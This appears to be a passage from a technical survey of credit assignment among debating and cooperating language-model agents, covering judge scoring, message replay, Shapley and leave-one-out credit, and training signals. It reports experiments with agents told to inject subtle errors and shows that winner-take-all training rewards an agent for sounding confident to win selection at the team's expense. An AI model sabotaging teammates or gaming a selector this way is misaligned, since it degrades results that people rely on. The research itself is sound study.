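Ebrahimi and colleagues ask GPT-4o mini how much each agent contributed, but don't ask it to estimate what would have happened without an agent. They give it the final answer, the agents' outputs and a log of the conversation. They use this method instead of Shapley values when agents communicate, because each coalition would need its own debate, and when a language model writes the final answer, because each coalition would need at least one more call to that model.

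The system uses these contributions to update a credibility score for each agent, which starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, it sets

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η is a learning rate, and the reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one. The system then gives credible agents more weight when it combines answers to later questions.

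The paper's worked examples don't follow this formula, which never raises an agent's credibility after a wrong answer. In the examples, after a wrong answer with a reward of −1, the credibility of agents with contributions of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 changed by about +2%, 0% and −2%. These changes fit a rule that first subtracts an equal share (0.2 for a team of five) from each contribution, with η = 0.1.

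In one of these examples, the team answered C when the right answer was B. The judge gave a contribution of 0.2 to an agent that had answered C throughout, and 0.4 to an agent that had answered B until an unexplained X replaced its answers. As a result, the agent that had answered B lost credibility and the one that had answered C didn't. The messages might justify this, but the answers alone suggest that the agent that answered C should have lost credibility instead.

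In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the system improved accuracy in nearly every setting. With Qwen2.5-7B agents on GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose by 10.5 points to 75.5%. In one setting, accuracy fell by 7 points. A plain majority vote still did better than the credibility system on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors in following mathematical reasoning.

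The system also depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B lowered the accuracy of the Qwen team on GSM8K by 54%. The smaller judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. On a set of 50 programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often accepted broken code. The credibility system solved 12% to 16% of the problems, while a single agent had solved 32% before any communication.

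Ebrahimi and colleagues say that the judge's scores closely approximate Shapley values. Their evidence is that credibility scores followed similar paths in teams that communicated, where the judge estimated each agent's contribution, and in teams that didn't, where the researchers calculated it with the Shapley formula. But these were different teams producing different answers. A direct test would be easy, since both methods can score the same answers when agents work separately. The better accuracy shows that the judge can often identify saboteurs, which is useful but much easier than estimating a Shapley value.

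In the worked examples, the judge's contributions are never negative and always add up to 1, so they describe shares of influence. Shapley values can be negative, so unlike shares, they can show that one agent helped while another did harm in the same debate. In the earlier vote with two right agents and one wrong one, the Shapley values were 7/12 for each right agent and −1/6 for the wrong one.

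## Can credit be worked out from the transcript, message by message?

Message replay restarts a recorded debate just before one message, tries other messages in its place, and counts how often the team succeeds. This measures how much the message helped, but a reliable estimate can take hundreds of reruns per message. Another approach needs no reruns and traces which earlier statements the final answer builds on. However, a link in the text doesn't prove that one agent influenced another, because debaters can often reach the same statement independently.

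### How message replay works

Chen and colleagues call their version of message replay C3. The agent writes several alternatives to its message from the same prompt, and C3 runs the rest of the conversation several times after each one. A message's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the others:

credit(j) = q(j) − average of q(k) over every message k other than j

q(j) is the share of runs in which the team succeeds after message j. Suppose an agent writes four messages and we run the rest of the debate four times after each one.

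| Message | Successes | Success rate | Average of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Including a message in its own average would shrink its credit. Message 1 would get 0.5 instead of 0.67. With only two messages, every credit would be half as large as it should be.

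Researchers call this average a leave-one-out baseline, which is easy to confuse with an agent's leave-one-out score. In message replay, every run includes the full team, and the average leaves out only the result of the message being scored. If every message gets the same number of runs, the credits at each point in the debate add up to 0. These credits can show that an agent wrote a better message than usual, but not that the team needs that agent.

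Chen and colleagues' deletion test, described earlier, shows how different these two questions are. Across all 150 maths questions, deleting the first agent's message raised or lowered the success rate by an average of about 16 points, though some of that is sampling error. The true success rates of that agent's alternative messages typically differed by only about 12 points. Deletion also had a large effect (17 points) on the half of the questions where the choice of message had the least influence on the final answer, so an agent can matter a lot to a team even if everything it might write would work about equally well.

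### When the credit is right on average

Chen and colleagues prove that C3's estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, under four conditions:

- The transcript records everything that affects what happens next.
- The agent writes the alternatives independently, with the same model, prompt and settings as before.
- Runs after different messages are independent of one another.
- The number of runs for each message doesn't depend on the results.

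The proof starts with the success rate after a message, which is an unbiased estimate of that message's true success rate. Each of the other messages is a random draw from the same agent, so its expected success rate is the agent's average. The expected difference between the two is therefore how far the message's true success rate is above the agent's average.

It's easy to break the last condition by accident. If a message leads to success half the time, and we run it a second time only when the first run fails, its measured success rate will average 62.5%. Similarly, if we replay a debate because it ended in a wrong answer, we shouldn't count the original failure as one of the runs.

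### How many runs a message needs

With n messages and c runs of each, the variance of a message's credit is

σ²/c × n/(n − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of a single run's result, which the formula assumes is the same after every message. If the team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, and four messages with four runs each give a standard error of 29 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 133 runs per message. The formula accounts for chance in the runs but not in which alternatives the agent happened to write.

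The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, using Qwen3-4B, and the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

Even four runs per message can give a useful ranking in a small team. Chen and colleagues tested a two-agent workflow in which one agent plans a solution to a maths problem and the other carries it out. They ranked four alternative plans by C3 credit and compared the result with a ranking from 16 fresh runs of each plan. The average rank correlation was 0.69. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so four runs did nearly as well as the noise in the reference ranking allowed.

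They also trained a critic, a small model that predicts a message's success rate. Once trained, it needs no new runs, but its correlation was only 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data didn't close the gap. These correlations exclude questions where one of the rankings was a complete tie, about a fifth of the total for the 0.69 and 0.29 figures.

Results were much less reliable in some of the other workflows. Chen and colleagues measured reliability by splitting each message's four runs into two pairs, ranking the messages separately with each pair, and correlating the two rankings. In the table, the spread is the typical difference between the true success rates of an agent's alternative messages, and the error is the standard error of a success rate measured from four runs. Both are square roots of the published average variances.

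| Workflow | Spread (points) | Error (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 28 | 15 | 0.64 |
| 2 agents taking 2 turns each | 18 | 13 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 16 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 12 | 19 | 0.16 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 10 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 5 | 22 | 0.01 |

Reliability falls mainly because the alternative messages have more similar effects, although the noise also grows somewhat. All six figures are for the first message in the workflow. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording probably makes little difference nine messages later. By the same calculation, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 100 runs in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain's reliability. The experiment doesn't show whether later messages in the ten-agent chain would be easier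 to rank.

The workflow with two parallel solvers is the closest to a debate, because one agent reads two separate attempts at the same problem. But Chen and colleagues measured the reliability of credit for the planner's message, not the solvers'. The solvers also never read each other's work, so the reliability of credit for debate messages could be higher or lower than 0.28.

Some of the messages with the highest credit are also likely to seem less helpful when tested again. Yang and colleagues selected 73 wrong-answer messages that seemed to help in a first set of runs, then tested each with 20 new repeats. Only 34 passed, and they estimate that chance alone could explain at most 11 to 21 of those, depending on the estimate. On average, the effects in the repeats were about a third as large as in the first runs.

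Yang and colleagues also tested whether replay is more useful than knowing which answers are right. They compared two rules that could each drop one of five messages before a final model read the rest. One used replay results for each message, and the other used only which messages had right answers and how well dropping each type had worked. With Gemma models, the replay rule was 1.61 percentage points more accurate. Almost all of this gain came from problems where all five answers were wrong. When there were both right and wrong answers, the two rules were equally accurate on 256 of 262 problems. Message replay may therefore add little when at least one agent has the right answer, though the agents in this test never debated.

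### Crediting nine messages in a debate

Three agents debating for three rounds write nine messages. If we change a first-round message, the agents have to rewrite six messages in each replay, three in each later round. If we change a second-round message, they have to rewrite three. Changing a final-round message needs no replay because we can put in the alternative answer and recount the vote.

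Suppose we compare each original message with three new alternatives, run each of the four versions four times, and leave the teammates' messages from the same round unchanged.

| Round | Messages to rewrite per run | New messages per credited message | New messages for all three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 + 16 × 6 = 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 16 × 3 = 51 | 153 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The total is 459 new messages, 51 times as many as in the original debate. If success rates are near 50%, the credits for earlier rounds would still have standard errors of about 29 points. Reducing those errors to 5 points would take more than 14,000 messages. Generating that many might be worthwhile for a debate that led to a serious mistake, but it's far too many for routine use.

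In a debate, A, B and C write their first messages at the same time, so when we replay A's message, we can either keep B's and C's or redraw them too. This problem doesn't arise when agents speak in turn. Take the 3–0 debate in which only A started out right. As in the redrawing example, each agent starts out right 60% of the time, and the team wins if at least one does.

| How to credit the first round | A | B | C | Total |
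|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both teammates' messages | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Treat A as speaking first, then B, then C | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Treat B as speaking first, then C, then A | 0.40 | −0.096 | −0.24 | 0.064 |
| Average over all six orders | 0.208 | −0.072 | −0.072 | 0.064 |

In the second row, we redraw B's and C's messages while crediting A's. The team would probably have won without A's right answer, so A gets little credit. In the third row, we already know that B and C were wrong, so A's right answer matters much more. Averaging the credit over the orders gives the Shapley values for redrawing that we calculated earlier. So when messages are simultaneous, we still have to choose between leave-one-out and Shapley, even with message replay.

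In this example, the other six messages all get 0, including those where B and C switch to the right answer. Once A has made its argument, B and C are certain to switch, so any alternative message from them would work equally well.

Each message's credit is the change in expected score from just before it to just after it. When agents speak in turn, the intermediate scores cancel, so the credits add up to the debate's result minus the team's average result. In simultaneous rounds, crediting the messages in any fixed order, or averaging the credits over different orders, gives the same total, but crediting each message while holding the teammates' messages fixed generally does not.

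### What replay can miss

Replaying a debate requires restoring everything that affects what happens next. If the debate uses only text, that means saving every prompt, reply and setting. If agents search the web, run code or keep private notes, the transcript may not be enough. Chen and colleagues allow random parts of the system to be redrawn from the same distribution, but they give no guarantee if something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn.

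Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, shows how much a hidden factor can matter. Suppose an agent's private notes are equally likely to favour method 1 or method 2, the agent always recommends the favoured method, and the team always succeeds. Two very different situations would produce the same transcripts:

- Method 1 always works, and method 2 works only when the notes favour it. Recommending method 1 instead of method 2 raises the average success rate by 50 points.
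- Method 2 always works, and method 1 works only when the notes favour it. Recommending method 1 instead of method 2 lowers the average success rate by 50 points.

We couldn't tell from more transcripts of the same kind which situation we were in, or even whether the recommendation deserves positive or negative credit. Zhang also proves that if we restore the same starting state, run both options and treat everything afterwards the same way, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect. In an ordinary text debate, the saved prompt contains everything the agent knew, so its notes aren't hidden. But the same prompt rarely occurs twice with different replies, so we still need new runs to compare the replies.

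We also can't save money by reusing recorded replies after changing an earlier message. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this with agents that fix software bugs, switching the model partway through a task and running the rest live. After early switches, about three-quarters of the runs differed from the recording at the next action, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. Switching the model is a bigger change than editing one message, so replies in a debate might stay valid for longer. Gonuguntla also had to rebuild the software environment for each restart by rerunning all the earlier commands.

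Feeding a saved transcript back into a model may not reproduce its original internal state. The order of calculations on the hardware affects rounding, which can slightly change the probability of the next token. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this on school maths problems by restarting a model mid-answer, at points where it had nearly chosen a different token. In the main test, re-feeding the text changed whether a token's credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases. Resuming twice from the saved internal state gave different results in 15.1% of cases.

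Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the errors roughly cancelled out. They disappeared when Matteson used software whose calculations don't depend on which other requests the hardware is processing.

This is probably a smaller problem for whole messages than for single tokens. In a debate, an agent normally starts each message by reading a text prompt, so feeding in the saved prompt repeats the original procedure, while restarting in the middle of a message does not. Rounding can still add some noise, and a single replay is weak evidence. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, when two runs had identical input, one reached the right final answer and the other didn't in 2.1% of comparisons for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss.

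### Dividing credit without reruns

The Semantic Shapley Value, from Jiang and colleagues, needs only one finished conversation. A language model identifies the parts of the output that earn points, then traces each one back to the earlier statements it builds on and the agents that wrote them. The method looks for the smallest sets of agents whose statements are enough to support each part, then divides the points with the Shapley formula.

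In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, five agents make these statements:

| Agent | Statement | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| A | A background fact | Nothing earlier |
| B | The key evidence | Nothing earlier |
| C | A rewording of the key evidence | B's statement |
| D | A longer summary | A's and B's statements |
| E | The answer | B's statement |

Only E's answer earns points. The analysis might find that two sets of agents support it, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. Since B and E are enough, the method discards the larger set. B and E each get half the credit, and the others get 0. A and D wrote accurate and relevant text, but the answer didn't use it.

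The method can also handle alternative routes to the same conclusion. In a medical example, either A and B together or C alone supports a diagnosis worth 10 points. The coefficients from the uniqueness proof are +1 for A and B together, +1 for C alone, and −1 for all three together. A and B each get 10 × (1/2 − 1/3) ≈ 1.7 points, and C gets 10 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 6.7.

In the 3–0 debate, B's and C's right answers trace back to A's argument. If one right answer is enough to support the result, A is the only necessary agent and gets the full point, as it does when we rerun the debate without each agent in turn. If we also require two matching votes, the smallest sets of agents that support the result are A and B, or A and C. A then gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. We can't tell from the transcript which version is right, because that depends on what we count as support.

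### Tests of the Semantic Shapley Value

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against a list of criteria. Three agents worked separately on different parts of each question. The table uses Kendall's rank correlation, which, like Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Rank correlation | Total error in points | Model calls per question |
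|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 6.6 | 14 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.1 | 55 |
| Language model asked to divide the credit | 0.479 | 12.9 | 14 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 96 |

Exact Shapley values were the reference, so the leave-one-out result shows how much leave-one-out scores differ from Shapley values, not how well they measure the effect of removing an agent. With four agents, the correlations fell to 0.665 for the Semantic Shapley Value and 0.443 for leave-one-out. The main analysis also left out criteria on which the scoring model gave inconsistent verdicts, which made up 22% of the criteria in a check of 15 questions.

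These agents never read one another's work, which is the biggest difference from debate. Jiang and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values by scoring different combinations of finished answers, without having to work out which agent had persuaded another. The test therefore shows that the method can often identify which answer meets which criterion, but not that it can trace influence through a conversation.

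One of the method's mistakes could be common in debates. Two agents suggested the same skin disease, and either answer alone met the criterion. The method credited only one agent, apparently because it treated the other's wording as too definite for a criterion that asked about a possible diagnosis. Debaters often give the same answer, so mistakes like this could undo the Shapley value's advantage in crediting redundant agents.

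A second experiment used four workflows in which agents did read one another's work: summarising meetings, calculating from tables and text, applying legal rules, and giving medical safety advice. Each had five agents and 50 cases. Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into each agent's output or removed the agent, then compared the drop in score with the agent's semantic credit. Spearman's rank correlation averaged 0.61 for weak errors, 0.87 for medium and strong errors, and 0.81 for removal.

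These results are encouraging, but the workflows made the task easier. The agents had separate responsibilities, and later agents weren't allowed to reconstruct missing information. If the agent that looks up the numbers fails, no other agent can supply them, so its statements naturally reflect its causal importance. In a debate, every agent can attempt the whole question. It was also easy to predict the low rank of the last agent in each workflow, because that agent only passed the text along.

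The amounts of credit could still be far off. In the medical workflow, the agent that recommended the next step got 22% of the semantic credit but accounted for 78% of the total drop when agents were removed. The agent that assessed risk got 38% of the credit but accounted for only 5% of the drop.

Low credit also doesn't mean an agent is harmless. In another workflow, the last agent merged and formatted the other agents' work. It got very little credit because it added few ideas, but corrupting it lowered the score sharply. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between an agent's contribution and its control over the output. Most debates have no final editor, but a model that reads the debate and writes the answer would have similar control.

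### Does support in the text show influence?

Jiang and colleagues tested 160 cases in which their method had traced an agent's statement to earlier ones. They removed the earlier statements from the agent's prompt and had the agent write again. As a control, they also rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning.

| Agent's prompt | How often the statement appeared (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 |
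| Rewritten with the same meaning | 96.0 |
| Supporting statements removed | 2.1 |

By their criteria, 149 of the 160 links passed. This is strong evidence that the links in these workflows usually reflect real influence on the next agent. It doesn't show how many links the method missed, or whether the linked statements changed the final score. The result may also depend on later agents having no other source for the information. In a maths debate, B might find the same solution even if we removed A's.

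The results also depend on which model analyses the text. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other models and found that only 6% to 55% of the detailed links matched those of the original model. The agent rankings were much more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. Part of the difference is that models divide the same reasoning into different numbers of steps. But agreement between models doesn't prove that their shared ranking is causally correct, since they could all make the same mistake.

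Such mistakes seem likely in debates. Earlier experiments showed that agents often change their answers without any information from teammates, or switch before writing any reasoning. An agent can therefore repeat a teammate's argument without having needed it, or adopt a teammate's answer and then write a different argument for it.

Suppose A starts out right, B starts out wrong, and both finish with the right answer. The table compares the Shapley values from rerunning the debate with the credit we would expect from tracing the text.

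| What happened | Rerunning the debate (A, B) | Tracing the text (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| B needed A's message and repeats its argument | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B would have corrected itself but repeats A's argument | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| B needed A's message but writes a new argument | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The first two cases can produce identical transcripts. To tell them apart, we have to give B another turn with only its own earlier answer, and repeat this enough times to see how often it corrects itself. That takes far fewer runs than replaying all nine messages, and tracing the text first can help us choose which changes of answer to test.

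## Which score suits training, weighting or dropping agents?

The best score depends on the decision. To decide whether to drop one agent, we need its leave-one-out score under re-run removal. For training, leave-one-out is also safer when scores come from removing agents, but leave-one-out and the Shapley value both work when scores come from redrawing messages. The Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed payment, although an owner can sometimes earn more by entering copies of the same agent.

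### Dropping agents

Agent A's leave-one-out score under re-run removal directly estimates how much accuracy the team would lose by dropping A. We can compare that loss with the tokens saved. In the earlier example of a three-round debate among five agents, dropping one agent saves 5,900 of the 17,500 tokens. The agent would have read or written 3,500 of those 5,900, and its teammates would have used the other 2,400 to read its replies.

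The leave-one-out score doesn't measure the effect of also dropping a second agent. In the earlier debate where only A and B start out right, all three agents score 0.

| Agents dropped | Agents left | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | The other two | 1 |
| A and C | B | 1 |
| B and C | A | 1 |
| A and B | C | 0 |

Each score of 0 is correct for a single removal, but adding two of them can be badly wrong. The loss from dropping both A and B is

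LOO(A) + [v(N without A) − v(N without A and B)]

The bracketed term is B's leave-one-out score in the team without A. Here it is 1, although B's score in the full team was 0. We should therefore recalculate the scores after each removal. After the first removal from a team of five, this means running four new teams of three, since we have already run the team of four.

The Shapley values are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. They correctly suggest that dropping both A and B would lose a full point, but they make dropping A alone look harmful when it would lose nothing.

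### What a training signal has to do

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, the training signal, that says how strongly to encourage that output. Training multiplies this signal by Ψ, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the output more likely. Ben-Gal and Tong call agent i's signal X gradient-correct if

average of Ψ × X = gradient of the team's expected reward

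The gradient is the direction in an agent's parameters that raises the team's reward fastest. If every agent is trained on the team's reward, its updates follow this gradient on average, but random variation in its teammates' answers makes them noisier.

We can reduce that noise by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. Suppose an agent is right with probability p = 0.6, the team succeeds exactly when the agent is right, and training can adjust p directly. Then Ψ is 1/0.6 after a right answer and −1/0.4 after a wrong one, so its expected value is 0. Subtracting any fixed number from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

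| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The best baseline here is 0.4, below the team's average reward of 0.6, because wrong answers are rarer and change the parameters more. Ben-Gal and Tong derive the best baseline for the general case and divide the noise in an update into three parts: a minimum that no baseline removes, the extra noise from using a baseline other than the best one, and any error in estimating the signal. A gradient-correct credit score can improve on the shared reward only by making updates less noisy, not by improving their average direction.

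### Why the removal experiment matters for training

Leave-one-out under removal subtracts the reward the team would get without the agent. That reward doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, so it is a valid baseline.

Apart from the leave-one-out score, the marginal contributions in the Shapley value compare smaller teams, so training on them may improve a team we don't plan to use. In a team of three, they make up two-thirds of the Shapley value's weight.

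Suppose a new way of writing lowers A's solo accuracy from 60% to 40%, leaves the accuracy of its pairs unchanged, and raises the full team's accuracy from 80% to 86%. A's leave-one-out score rises by 6 points. Its Shapley value falls by (20 − 6)/3 ≈ 4.7 points, so training on the Shapley value would discourage a change that helps the team.

Redrawing avoids this problem because every coalition score is a score for the full team. Each marginal contribution is then gradient-correct, and so is the Shapley value, because its weights add up to 1. In the 3–0 debate, A's redrawing credit was 0.40 under leave-one-out and about 0.21 under Shapley, but over many debates, training on either would give A's first message the same average update.

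Redrawing can take a lot of compute, but a model can learn the coalition scores from ordinary training runs. Ben-Gal and Tong propose hiding a random subset of the agents' outputs and training a critic to predict the reward from the rest. If we subtract the critic's prediction from the actual reward, the signal stays gradient-correct even when the critic is inaccurate, as long as the critic's input excludes the output of the agent we are scoring. Subtracting one critic prediction from another doesn't have this guarantee.

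### Why rewarding the chosen agent is biased

Winner-take-all training rewards an agent only when the team uses its answer. In the earlier example with two agents and a router, the router picked agent 1's answer 80% of the time. The table also shows agent 1's average reward under this training and the reward agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward that agent 2 loses | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 |
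|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| wrong | right | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is the sum of the two before it, so agent 1 is rewarded both for what it adds and for what it takes from agent 2.

Excess credit biases training only when agent 1 can change how often the router picks it. If the router had a fixed 80% chance of picking agent 1, whatever agent 1 wrote, the reward taken from agent 2 would act as a valid baseline.

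Suppose agent 1 is right 50% of the time and agent 2 is right 70%. The router picks agent 1 50% of the time if agent 1 writes plainly and 80% if it sounds confident. Sounding confident raises agent 1's average winner-take-all reward from 0.25 to 0.40 but lowers the team's accuracy from 60% to 54%. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that winner-take-all maximises the agent's own expected reward from being selected, and that the bias comes from the reward the agent takes from competitors.

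They also tested this in eight small simulated systems with three agents each. Winner-take-all ended below shared reward in all eight. On a scale where 0 is the starting performance and 1 is the best possible, winner-take-all averaged 0.85 and shared reward averaged 0.99.

A debate could create a similar incentive if we reward agents for voting for the winning answer when it is right. An agent could then earn more by joining a majority that would have won without its vote.

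### Training three agents and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong's main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on the GSM8K school maths problems. The agents answered separately, a router picked one answer, and training used only that answer's grade. The researchers couldn't observe how the team would have scored without a given agent, so they estimated it from the answers the router had picked.

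With three agents, the estimate was often much too noisy. The mean squared size of its updates was 1.9 times that of shared reward early in training and 15.4 times at the end. With exact removal scores, which need a grade for every answer, the ratio was 0.26 early on and 0.48 at the end. The estimate was noisy because it corrects for unpicked answers by dividing by the router's probability of picking each one. If the router picks an agent 1% of the time, each of those picks counts 100 times.

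Ben-Gal and Tong then designed a hybrid signal that avoids this division and was about 27% less noisy than shared reward, but it didn't improve training. Over seven runs per signal, agents gained 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid, and the differences were well within the noise.

Teammates' luck should matter more in a larger team, so the next experiment used nine agents. Three were untrained. The other six were three copies each of two agents, and each of an agent's three copies trained on a different signal. The router chose each of the nine answers with equal probability, which kept the removal estimate from becoming too noisy. The table shows the average change in accuracy after 500 updates.

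| Learning rate | Shared reward (points) | Winner-take-all (points) | Removal estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

The planned test covered the three lowest learning rates. At those rates, the copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). When each signal used its own best learning rate, the removal estimate led shared reward by 5.5 points, although the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 20.0. The removal estimate beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which wasn't enough to show a difference.

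This is good evidence that less noisy credit can help larger teams. It doesn't test the bias of winner-take-all, because the router ignores the answers, which removes that bias. It doesn't test the Shapley value either. Improving an agent's accuracy helps every team that includes it, so with this router even a Shapley value based on removal would have pushed each agent in the right direction, with average updates about 2.8 times as large.

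### Training agents that debate for several rounds

The nine agents never read one another's work, but in a debate, A's first message can change everything its teammates write afterwards. We therefore have to be more careful about the baseline.

Vote deletion doesn't provide a valid score for training agents. In the earlier debate where only A started out right, A's leave-one-out score was 1/2 if it convinced one teammate and 0 if it convinced both. Training on these scores could teach A to convince only one teammate.

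Rerunning the whole debate without A gives a valid baseline for all of A's messages. But every message then gets the same credit, even if the first was excellent and the second was harmful.

A baseline for a single message can be more precise. To train A's first message, we can keep B's and C's first answers and rerun the later rounds without A. To train A's second message, we can keep the whole first round, including A's first message, and remove only A's later messages. This baseline would be wrong for training A's first message, because it depends on the content of that message.

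Ben-Gal and Tong's theory covers this kind of round-by-round structure, but it assumes that every agent in every round has its own parameters, whereas a debater normally uses the same model throughout. Adding up the updates from all of a debater's messages should handle this, although their experiments don't test it.

### Training on the removal baseline

CCPO, the method Li and colleagues use to train their Thinker and Solver, credits the Thinker with the team's reward minus the Solver's solo reward. They compare this with giving both agents the team's reward.

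CCPO did better in 13 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark when used with GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, it led by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models. On AMC23, a much smaller set, the difference ranged from −12.5 to +15 points. With GSPO, another training method, CCPO did better in seven combinations, worse in five, and the same in three.

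These results are weak evidence that the removal baseline helped, because each comes from a single training run and CCPO used extra computation. Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, which slightly adjusts the team's reward using the agents' ratings of themselves and each other. CCPO and SEPO each won six comparisons and tied three under GSPO.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the baseline helps the Thinker. GRPO already compares the team's four attempts at each problem with one another. The Solver's four solo attempts are separate runs, so they carry no information about which of the Thinker's four messages was best. Subtracting their scores should add noise without improving the average direction of the update. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, by contrast, the baseline used teammates' answers from the same run, so it could cancel some of the random variation in those answers.

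CCPO also changes the Solver's reward to combine its results with and without the Thinker, and any real gain might come from that change. Li and colleagues found that removing the Thinker lowered the trained Solvers' MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points, which shows that the Solvers used its messages. But they didn't report the same check for teams trained on shared reward, so we can't tell whether the credit rule increased that reliance.

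How a method processes its signal also matters, because a signal that reduces noise under one method may increase it under another. GRPO usually divides each signal by its spread across the attempts. Ben-Gal and Tong's hybrid signal was less noisy than shared reward until they did this, after which its updates had 1.9 times the mean squared size.

### SHARP uses leave-one-out despite its name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy). A planner divides a research question into subtasks, and workers use search tools to complete them. Every agent runs on the same model. The reward combines the team's success, each agent's credit and whether its tool calls were valid.

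SHARP is named after Shapley, but it credits each worker with a single leave-one-out score. It masks the worker's part of the finished run, keeps the other agents' interactions, and measures how much the result changes. Because this is message deletion, the remaining text may still contain what the worker found. If it does, the guarantee for leave-one-out under removal doesn't apply, because the baseline depends on the worker's own output.

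The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' scores, with negative scores counted as 0. A planner with one helpful worker and one harmful worker therefore gets the same credit as a planner with one helpful worker and one that did nothing.

SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a planner-and-worker system trained on shared reward. The table shows an ablation on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of research.

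| Credit used in training | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Planner and workers | 50.76 |

The gain from using both kinds of credit is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that individual credit helped, but the version without credit has the same score as MATPO, so the comparison may also reflect other differences between the systems. The ablation also has no version with real Shapley values.

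After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and the other 83% or so scored 0. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of this work may be redundant or neutral, and calls for research on more aggressive pruning. But if two workers found the same essential fact, both could score 0, and pruning both would lose that fact.

### Shapley credit for finished claims

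*Recursive Collective Intelligence* gives the clearest evidence that the choice of credit score can matter. Copies of Qwen3.5-4B searched software documentation for planted contradictions, and the team's answer combined every agent's claims. The method calculates Shapley credit by scoring different combinations of the finished claims, without running the agents again.

The illustrative run mentioned earlier has four real contradictions to find. Each one found adds 0.25 to the team's score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. The last column is calculated here for comparison.

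| Agent's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true, one also found by the second agent | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| The shared true claim and one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
| Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

Shapley and leave-one-out scores penalize false claims in the same way. They differ only in how they credit the finding that two agents share. Shapley splits the credit between the two agents, while leave-one-out gives them none.

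In the training experiment, the team's reward was its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of claims that are true) with recall (the share of contradictions found). The table shows results for teams of four after 40 training steps.

| Training signal | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Own success | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Team reward | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
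| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 |

With eight agents, Shapley credit still had the best F1, but its lead over the untrained team was only 0.6 points (20.1% against 19.5%). Precision improved more, from 33.9% to 49.7%.

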